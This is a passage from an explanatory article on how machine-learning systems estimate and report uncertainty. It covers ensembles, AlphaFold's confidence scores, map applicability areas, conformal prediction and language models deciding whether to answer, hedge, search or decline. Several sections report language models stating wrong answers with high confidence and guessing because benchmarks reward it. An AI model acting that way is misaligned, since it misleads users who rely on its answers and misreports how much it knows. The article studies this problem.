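| 5 km | 1 km | 8.0 m |
| 2.5 km | 1.5 km | 8.7 m |
| 8 km | 4 km | 10.0 m |

The point at 2.5 km has measurements on both sides, but they are too far away to help much. At 8 km the prediction is just the average height. Neural networks make similar default guesses on unfamiliar input, but here the error bar shows that the prediction is a default.

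The error bars depend only on where the surveyor measured and on the assumed $k$, not on the measured heights, so they will be too narrow if the ground is more rugged than $k$ implies.

### Why ordinary networks need an ensemble

Training a neural network penalises errors only on the training examples, so its confidence on other inputs depends on the shape of the fitted function. For example, a classifier fitted to examples with $x$ between −1 and 1 might give "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. That probability is 88% at $x = 1$ and more than 99.9999% at $x = 10$, far from any example.

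A Gaussian process in effect compares every curve that fits the measurements and reports how much those curves differ at the new place. An ensemble does something similar with a few networks. An engineer trains, for example, five copies from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The training data make the copies agree on familiar input, but they can differ on unfamiliar input, and averaging turns their disagreement into lower confidence. If three networks give a photograph a 95% chance of showing a cat and the other two give it 5%, the ensemble's probability is 59%.

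But the members of an ensemble don't always disagree more outside their training data. A random forest, a popular method for making environmental maps, is an ensemble of decision trees, and beyond the edge of its data each tree repeats the value it gave at the edge. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) shows that the spread among the trees stays the same however far a prediction lies outside the data.

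### Confidence when the data change

In the classic comparison of these methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images, text and records of ad clicks, then tested them on data that differed increasingly from the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the images became more distorted. Adjusting the temperature, which had worked for Anthropic's early models, gave good calibration on ordinary test images but not on heavily distorted ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some categories with random new ones, the corrected model had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected one. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, most methods classified them as digits with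 high confidence.

Ensembles of ten networks did best on most tests, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Size alone didn't explain the advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy distortion. In the text test, a small network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then received posts on ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics.

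Later work has found similar failures in language models, where P(IK) scores and truthfulness probes can both do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that networks drift towards a default guess, which would be 10% for each of ten equally common digits. That finding can still be consistent with the confident digit predictions if confidence falls more slowly than accuracy.

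### How AlphaFold learns its confidence

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. It also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how well that part of the shape would match one determined by experiment.

The "p" stands for "predicted", and LDDT is the actual score, which researchers can work out only when they have an experimental structure to compare with. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the calculation. It takes the pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, and finds the share of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within a tolerance $\delta$, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The score is the average over four tolerances:

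$$\mathrm{LDDT} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\delta \,\in\, \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \text{share of distances right to within } \delta$$

If a prediction gets 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the distances right at the four tolerances, it scores 0.825, or 82.5 on AlphaFold's scale.

AlphaFold 2 predicts this score with a small extra component, the confidence head, which takes the network's internal representation of each residue as input. During training the true structure is known, so the training procedure can compute the real score and adjust the head to predict it.

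AlphaFold 3 needed a different procedure for training its confidence head, because it starts from random atom positions and removes the noise over many steps. Ordinary training covers one step at a time, so it never produces a whole structure to score. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model generate whole structures during training, using fewer and larger steps, and trained the confidence head to predict the accuracy scores of those structures.

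Users see the values as colours on the structure. The cut-offs at 70 and 90 come from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), which predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins.

| pLDDT | Colour | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Backbone right, and about 80% of side chains point the right way |
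| 70–90 | Cyan | Backbone generally right |
| 50–70 | Yellow | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Orange | Probably no fixed shape |

pLDDT measures confidence only in a residue's local surroundings, so two halves of a protein can both score very high while their position relative to each other is wrong. To show confidence in relative position, AlphaFold provides a separate chart of predicted errors between pairs of residues.

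### How well AlphaFold's confidence tracks its errors

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with the actual score for 10,215 protein chains whose structures came out after the training data ended. Residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an average actual score of about 89, and those with a pLDDT of 50 averaged about 50, so pLDDT was very well calibrated. The correlation was 0.73, so pLDDT accounted for about half of the variation in actual scores between residues.

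Even the dark blue parts of an AlphaFold prediction, where its confidence is highest, aren't as good as an experiment. According to *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, these very confident predictions differ from experimental models about twice as much as two high-resolution experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms differ from each other.

A low pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, can mean that AlphaFold failed or that the region is disordered and has no single shape to predict. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used low pLDDT to detect disorder and got an AUROC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialised tool they compared it with. They cite an estimate that 37–50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered, and AlphaFold had no confident prediction for 42%. But they warn that some low-confidence regions do take a fixed shape when the protein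 binds to a partner.

### Invented structure in disordered regions

AlphaFold 2 usually draws a disordered region as a long, loose ribbon that doesn't look like a real structure, so readers can see that the prediction is unreliable there. AlphaFold 3 can lose this warning. It generates sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain, and it sometimes fills a disordered region with compact, plausible structure.

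Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination. To reduce it, they added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, so that the new model would learn to draw ribbons too. They also changed how the system ranks its candidate structures, favouring those with more surface exposed to the surrounding liquid. They report that the extra training data greatly reduced the problem, and that the remaining invented regions usually have very low confidence. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) stresses that the head that produces the confidence scores learns to predict error rather than to generate structure.

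AlphaFold 3 sometimes assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared the model's confidence with experimental records for 72 mostly disordered proteins and counted 22% of residues as hallucinations. That figure combines two errors: confident predictions of structure in regions that experiments show to be disordered, and low confidence where the protein does have a fixed shape. Running the model with different random starting points hardly changed the confidence values, so repetition didn't reveal the errors.

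Abramson and colleagues show a similar case with cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closed when a drug binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without the drug, and all ten samples of the protein on its own were closed.

AlphaFold 2 also gives high confidence to some implausible structures, most often very long, bent helices. Sarti and Cazals (2026) built a second score from how many neighbours each residue has in *Fold or flop*. In 15.8% of 23,393 predicted human structures, at least a tenth of the residues had high confidence (a pLDDT of 70 or more) but a very poor score on this second measure. In 2.1%, at least half did. These shares depend on a score that couldn't be checked against a full set of right answers, but the paper convincingly explains the high confidence by pointing out that pLDDT measures only short stretches, and each short stretch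 of a long helix looks normal.

A high confidence score for a predicted structure also doesn't cover everything a user might infer from that structure. Biologists often want to know how a mutation changes a protein's shape, but *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 was no better at predicting these changes where its confidence score, pLDDT, was higher.

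### The area where a map's error rate applies

Scientists make global maps of things like soil or tree cover from a limited number of field samples. A model learns how the samples relate to variables such as rainfall and temperature, whose values are known everywhere, and then fills in the rest of the map. One global map of soil worms was built with no samples from central Africa or north-east Asia but showed predictions for both.

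Meyer and Pebesma propose publishing an "area of applicability" with such maps. It measures distance by conditions, not kilometres, so a mountain can be far from the data even if someone took samples in the valley below it. The calculation for a new location $k$ goes like this:

1. Put every variable on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance to the model, for example how much the error grows when someone shuffles that variable's values.
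3. Find the straight-line distance $d_k$ from the new location to the nearest training sample in these weighted variables.
4. Divide by $\bar{d}$, the average distance between all pairs of training samples, to get the dissimilarity index:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar{d}}$$

In their small illustration, the average distance is 124.1 and the new point is 114.05 from its nearest sample, so its index is 0.92.

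The threshold comes from cross-validation, the usual way to estimate a model's error. The analyst splits the samples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for every group. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for each training sample in the same way, using its distance to the nearest sample in a different group. They set the threshold at the largest of these values, ignoring outliers, which they define as values above

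$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. Locations above the threshold are less like the training data than anything in the test, so the measured error rate says nothing about them.

They tested this in 972 simulations where they knew the true values, and on average the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error. In one simulation, a random forest trained on 50 points scattered across Europe had a cross-validation error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. Parts of the Alps and the Norwegian coast were outside the area. The spread among the trees' predictions did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

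The area depends on how the analyst splits the samples. When each of the 50 points became a tight cluster of ten, a random split gave an error of 0.019, but only for a small area near the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 for a much larger area. Both figures were roughly right for their own areas, so an error rate means little without the area it applies to.

These simulations make the method look better than it is, because the variables fully determined the answer. In an earlier draft, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) expected distance to predict error less well in harder tasks. They also noted that one isolated sample can make a remote region look covered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training samples lie within the threshold distance.

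### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It needs $n$ graded questions not used in training and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$.

1. For each graded question, record how surprising the right answer was to the model, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
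2. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 questions and a failure rate of 10%, that is the 90th.
3. For a new question, return every possible answer that is no more surprising than this cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off:

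$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds even for a bad model, which will return larger sets, but it applies only to the average across questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about well-known people, and their sets contain the right answer 97% of the time, while sets for obscure people contain it 62% of the time. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it is little use to someone asking about an obscure economist. A developer can compute a separate cut-off for each region, but each region needs its own graded questions, as with multicalibration. If users start asking different kinds of questions, even the average guarantee no longer applies.

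Open-ended text adds the problem of listing the possible answers. A developer can sample some from the model, but the resulting set can't contain a right answer the model never gives.

### What carries over to language models

AlphaFold's confidence head carries over most directly to language models. P(IK) and the probes on activations are similarly trained on the model's own graded answers. AlphaFold had the advantage of a large public archive of experimental structures and one formula that grades every part of a prediction. Short factual questions come close to these conditions, but a paragraph of local history usually has no reference answer to grade it against.

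The mapmakers' practice of stating where an error rate applies would also work for language models. A developer could publish accuracy for the subjects it has tested and mark the others as untested. When checking a confidence score, it should leave out whole subjects, as the mapmakers left out whole clusters. Otherwise, the result will apply only to questions similar to the graded ones.

Distance from the training data is much harder to transfer. A map uses the same short list of variables everywhere, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a question is from trillions of words of text. They can turn questions into vectors and compare those, but the vector for "When was Mark Bils born?" will be close to the vectors for the same question about other economists, whose birthdays are no help in predicting his. Distance is informative on a map because places with similar climates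 tend to have similar vegetation. For birthdays, $k$ between any two people is essentially zero, so the Gaussian process formula doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a birthday unless the data include it.

For arbitrary facts like these, the number of training documents that contain the fact is a better guide to reliability than distance. Kandpal and colleagues showed that a rough version of this count predicts accuracy, but outsiders can't count documents in a secret training set. A language model may also fail to retain a fact from its training data, whereas a Gaussian process keeps all its measurements.

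Training an ensemble of five large models costs about five times as much as training one. Asking one model the same question five times is not a substitute, because all five answers come from the same parameters. Using models from different companies avoids the training cost, but Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude suggests that such models often make the same mistakes.

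## Deciding whether to answer, hedge, look it up or decline

A model that is 60% sure Mark Bils was born in 1958 could state the year plainly, hedge, run a search or decline. The right choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a confidence score alone can't determine it.

### The confidence needed to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is:

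$$p - c\,(1 - p)$$

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer "1958", because it would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of 3, it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should decline or give a safer answer. "Between 1956 and 1960", which had a 90% chance of being right in the earlier example, would earn an average of 0.6 points at that penalty if the grader gave it full credit.

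The $p$ in the formula is the actual probability that the answer is right. A model that reports 90% confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time will answer when the penalty is 3, and lose points on average. The rule therefore works only when the model's confidence is calibrated for that kind of question.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so a wrong answer carries no penalty and the threshold for answering is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes. They call the proof trivial, but the result matters because so many tests are scored this way. Of ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine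 gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to developers, who use these scores to choose between models and training methods. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on almost every leaderboard. They conclude that adding one more test for hallucinations would change little while the main tests still reward guessing.

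A real pair of models shows the effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to answer, not because it knew less.

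There is less direct evidence that test scoring affects how models behave, since neither paper trains a model under two scoring systems and compares the results. The finetuning experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues provides some of this evidence, because their model learned to guess or abstain depending on the points offered.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. Each question would include an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence $t$, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. Some human exams have used similar scoring, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. The researchers want evaluators to add the instruction to benchmarks that developers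 already care about, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repair.

The idea of penalizing wrong answers is old, but graders have usually done it without telling the model. A cautious model then scores better than a bold one if the penalty is heavy and worse if it is light, since neither can adjust to a penalty it doesn't know. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do best at every penalty level by changing how often it declines to answer.

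The 2026 paper tests how this would affect a developer's choices. It adds a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rules stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
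| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they looked at the score with a stated penalty.

The models in the experiment also followed the threshold rule badly. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Stating the rules therefore reveals overconfidence without correcting it. As Kalai and colleagues concede, people also seldom state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, so the model has to judge for itself that a made-up weight limit for a lift matters more than a made-up expansion of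 an acronym.

### AA-Omniscience and its three numbers

One widely followed benchmark does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, though it doesn't say by how much. A second language model then grades each reply as right ($R$), partly right ($P$), wrong ($W$) or not attempted ($A$). With $N$ questions in all, the three numbers are:

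$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{N} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{P + W + A} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{R - W}{N}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate can be near zero for a model that knows almost nothing, if it nearly always declines. On one leaderboard for the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

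The net score is the threshold rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

Hedging a guess has little effect on the score. In one of the grader's examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a reply suggests "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" but includes an admission of not knowing, it counts as not attempted. It earns nothing for including the right name and would lose nothing if both names were wrong.

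### The same net score from opposite policies

In September 2026, two of the best models got almost the same net score on this test in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Google's Argon, and 63% and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Out of every 100 questions, Argon failed to answer 50 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 15% of those, or 7.5. Astra failed to answer 37 correctly and gave wrong answers to 51% of those, or 18.9.

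| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Declined or partly right | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Score with no penalty | 50 | 63 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 27.5 | 6.3 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −17.5 | −107.1 |

The published net scores, which use a penalty of 1, are 42 and 43. They differ slightly from the table because the published accuracies and rates are rounded.

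Astra answered about 24 more questions per 100 than Argon did, with about 13 more right and 11 more wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, these nearly cancel out, so the tie depends on the choice of penalty. Astra is the better choice for someone who can easily spot a wrong answer, and Argon is better for someone who would act on it. The last two rows may slightly understate how well both models would do, since either might have declined more often if the prompt had stated a heavier penalty.

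In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version that drops questions that had become too easy, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined, or was only partly right, on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%, meaning that when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it would score about −29.

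Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the new version, 4% at its medium reasoning setting, and Argon also has a rate of 4% at its high setting. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) reported a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon. The reasoning setting may explain the difference, because Franzen's other independent results for Carbon come from its high setting. That would fit the finding by Ren and colleagues that more reasoning often makes models worse at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

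Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the ranking score on accuracy on this test and 5% on 1 minus the hallucination rate. That gives developers a reason to let models decline, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but unlike the net score, this formula can lower a model's score when it replaces a refusal with a right answer. For example, if a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals turns one refusal into a right answer, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, and the test's contribution to its ranking score falls from 10.04 points to 10.00.

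### What abstaining costs

If a model's confidence reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the model can decline to give the wrong ones while withholding few right ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) estimate how many right answers a model withholds when its confidence doesn't separate them well. In the simulation described earlier (AUROC 0.71), 75% of the answers are right and 25% are wrong. The model declines whenever its confidence is below a cut-off. When the cut-off is high enough that only 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, the model also withholds 52% of its right answers.

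Per 100 questions, the stricter policy gives 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 refusals, so about one in eight of its answers is still wrong. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of $c$, the score changes from 75 − 25$c$ to 36 − 5$c$, so the stricter policy scores higher only when $c$ is above 1.95.

The better a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the fewer right answers it withholds. At an AUROC of 0.85 it withholds about 28% of them, and that share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. If that range is close to a ceiling, as they suspect, developers will always have to choose between withholding a lot of knowledge and stating a lot of falsehoods.

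### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a *confident* error and letting the model hedge. Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a calibrated confidence of 60%, so that about 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If it declines to give any of them, it withholds the 60 right answers to avoid the 40 wrong ones. If it states them all plainly, it presents 40 falsehoods as facts. If it adds a hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely", they get all 60 right answers and a fair warning about the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues compare this with a doctor whom patients trust for saying which diagnoses are firm and which are guesses.

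The threshold rule gives another reason to hedge. A developer has to set one penalty for everybody, but how much an error matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the answer. A hedge lets readers decide whether the answer is reliable enough for their purpose. Someone settling a bet about Bils's age can use "probably 1958", while someone writing his obituary should check it.

A model's hedges are useful only if they reflect its own uncertainty, and current models are bad at this. Yona and colleagues measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence, averaged over levels of confidence. A model scores 1 if the match is perfect and 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

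Whether training can fix this is a separate question, but there are also objections to the goal.

One objection to hedging is that users like decisive answers, which is partly why post-training produces them. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for hedges in fiction or brainstorming, and that in a long reply the model can flag just a single date or line of code. That answers the complaint about clutter, but a company whose model hedges may still lose users to one whose model doesn't.

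Another objection is that models may already represent which of their answers are true, so researchers should build better probes rather than settle for hedging. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal for truth covers the whole range of obscure facts, because probes transfer poorly to new kinds of question. The evidence supports that doubt, but declining properly only requires a model to recognise that it hasn't stored a fact, which is easier than recognising whether an answer is true. Aijaz and colleagues' probes detected missing facts with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, though only on clear-cut cases. This suggests that the usual 0.70 to 0.85 isn't a ceiling.

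A faithfully worded claim can still be false, and as the conspiracy-theory example showed, it may not even carry a hedge. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them. When the model does hedge, the error remains but no longer counts as a hallucination under their definition. In the 60% example, there are still 40 wrong answers after the hedges are added. Hedging helps only if readers notice the warning and act on it, so researchers should keep counting total errors as well as confident ones.

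### Whether models know more or know their limits better

Yona and colleagues also claimed in May 2026, before Argon came out, that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and little from models recognising which facts they lack. Results from the first version of AA-Omniscience allow a rough check. The GPT-5 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, with the net score calculated from the other two. The Gemini 3 Pro Preview figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

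| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 42 |

OpenAI's progress fits the claim. If Astra had kept GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate, its higher accuracy alone would have raised the net score from −10 to 33, which is most of the gain. The best accuracy by any model on this version also rose, from 39% in November 2025 to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

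Google's progress is an exception, because the newer Gemini model gave fewer wrong answers only by declining more often. Wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to 7.5, while accuracy fell by 4 points.

A model that declines more often isn't necessarily better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues warn that developers can cut hallucinations just by raising the confidence threshold for answering. In their simulation, a threshold high enough to remove four-fifths of the errors also removed 52% of the right answers. Argon made about four-fifths fewer errors than the older Gemini model but gave only 7% fewer right answers. Either Argon is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or the older model could already do so and answered anyway.

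A third possibility is that Argon could answer a good deal more questions correctly than the older model but declines some that it would get right. The test didn't measure how many questions Argon would get right if it had to guess. If the figure were 55%, Argon would be giving 91% of its right answers and holding back 83% of its wrong ones. Treated as a confidence score with two values, its choice to answer or decline would then have an AUROC of 0.87, above the usual range. If the figure were 65%, the AUROC would be an ordinary 0.78. Running the same questions with an instruction to guess would show whether this explanation is right.

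The claim was a fair account of progress up to early 2026, and it still describes OpenAI's models. It no longer holds across the field, because Argon matched Astra's net score with 13 fewer right answers per 100. That result also shows that at least one large developer will now accept lower accuracy to reduce errors.

### When to search

Many systems can look things up, but they still need to track their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards making something up when a search finds nothing. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes awareness of uncertainty more useful, because the system has to decide when to search and how far to believe the results.

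The threshold rule extends to the first decision. Let $r$ be the chance that the answer will be right after a search, and let $s$ be the cost of searching, in points. Searching is better than answering from memory when $r - c(1-r) - s$ is greater than $p - c(1-p)$, which simplifies to:

$$p < r - \frac{s}{1 + c}$$

If a search leads to the right answer 95% of the time and loses 0.1 points, and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the system should search whenever its confidence is below 90%. It is 60% confident of Bils's birth year, so it should look that up, but it should give Obama's from memory. A higher penalty for wrong answers or a smaller deduction for searching moves the cut-off closer to 95%. If nobody has published the fact, a search is unlikely to find it, and the system should decline instead.

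Yona and colleagues say that search agents overuse their tools. They cite several studies that found systematic overuse, but give no figures for how common it is. The problem tends not to show up in tests, because an agent that looks up everything gets the same marks for its final answers as one that searches only when it needs to. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to mark agents down for searching for facts they already know, even when the answer is right.

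With the numbers above, searching too often is a smaller mistake than searching too rarely. Looking up a fact the model already knows for certain loses 0.2 points, 0.1 for the search and 0.1 for the risk of a misleading page. Failing to look up Bils's birth year loses 0.6. A badly calibrated agent should therefore lean towards searching, at least when the penalty for each search is small. Unnecessary searches still add up over thousands of steps, and an agent that can recognise what it knows would avoid them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge could work well with search if they usually abstain instead of guessing, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did, with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%. They also note that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym in the question refers to.

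### Weighing what a search finds

Sometimes the page a search returns contradicts the model's memory. Which to believe depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose the model is 60% sure of 1958, the page says 1961, and pages of that kind are right 80% of the time. If the two make errors independently and would hardly ever make the same one, there are three ways they could disagree:

| | Chance before comparing | Chance given that they disagree |
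|---|---|---|
| Memory right, page wrong | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 23% |
| Page right, memory wrong | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 62% |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 15% |

The system should answer 1961 with a hedge, or look for a second page. If it had remembered 1958 with well-calibrated 99% confidence, the same calculation would give 1958 a 95% chance of being right, and the system should keep that answer.

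An overconfident model, such as one that is 99% sure of dates it gets right 60% of the time, will trust its own answer when it should have deferred to the page. A model that has no useful estimate of its own confidence has to follow a fixed policy. If that policy is to always believe the page, the model will repeat the page's errors.

The assumption that errors are independent is also shaky, because models learn from the same web they search. If a model learned a false date from a much-copied page, its search may well return a copy of that page. The search result will then match the model's memory, but that is no evidence that the date is right.

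## Training language models to report their uncertainty

Choosing when to answer, hedge or search requires a confidence score that tracks accuracy. Ordinary post-training usually makes these scores less reliable, so researchers have tried training models directly to report their uncertainty.

### What post-training does to calibration

*The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score. In the table, "confident" answers are those that scored at least 0.95. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

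| Model | Confident wrong answers, base → chat | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → chat | Calibration error, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

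The paper emphasises that confident errors rose 10 to 35 times. This overstates the change, because the chat models were also confident much more often when they were right. The middle column allows for this and still shows a serious problem. Answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time, a standard the base models met and the chat models missed by a wide margin. The chat models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these questions, which explains some, but not most, of their extra calibration error.

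Confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly Wikipedia views. That range is wide, but it loosely fits the idea that a half-familiar name is enough to stop a model from declining to answer.

Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format rather than from changes to the parameters. When the researchers gave chat models the same bare prompts as base models, Mistral 7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, and those of Llama 3 8B fell from 637 to 108. The base versions made 63 and 18. By these counts, the format accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral and 85% in Llama, although the paper concludes that the changed parameters account for most of it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a related effect, in which chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

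The rewards used in post-training also push confidence up. Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate human ratings, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these reward models tend to give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct.

A common alternative, direct preference optimisation or DPO, needs no reward model. It uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

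$$-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. This penalty shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it by becoming more certain. That is harmless when the model knows the fact. When it doesn't, *The Alignment Paradox* argues, the model can only become more certain of a guess.

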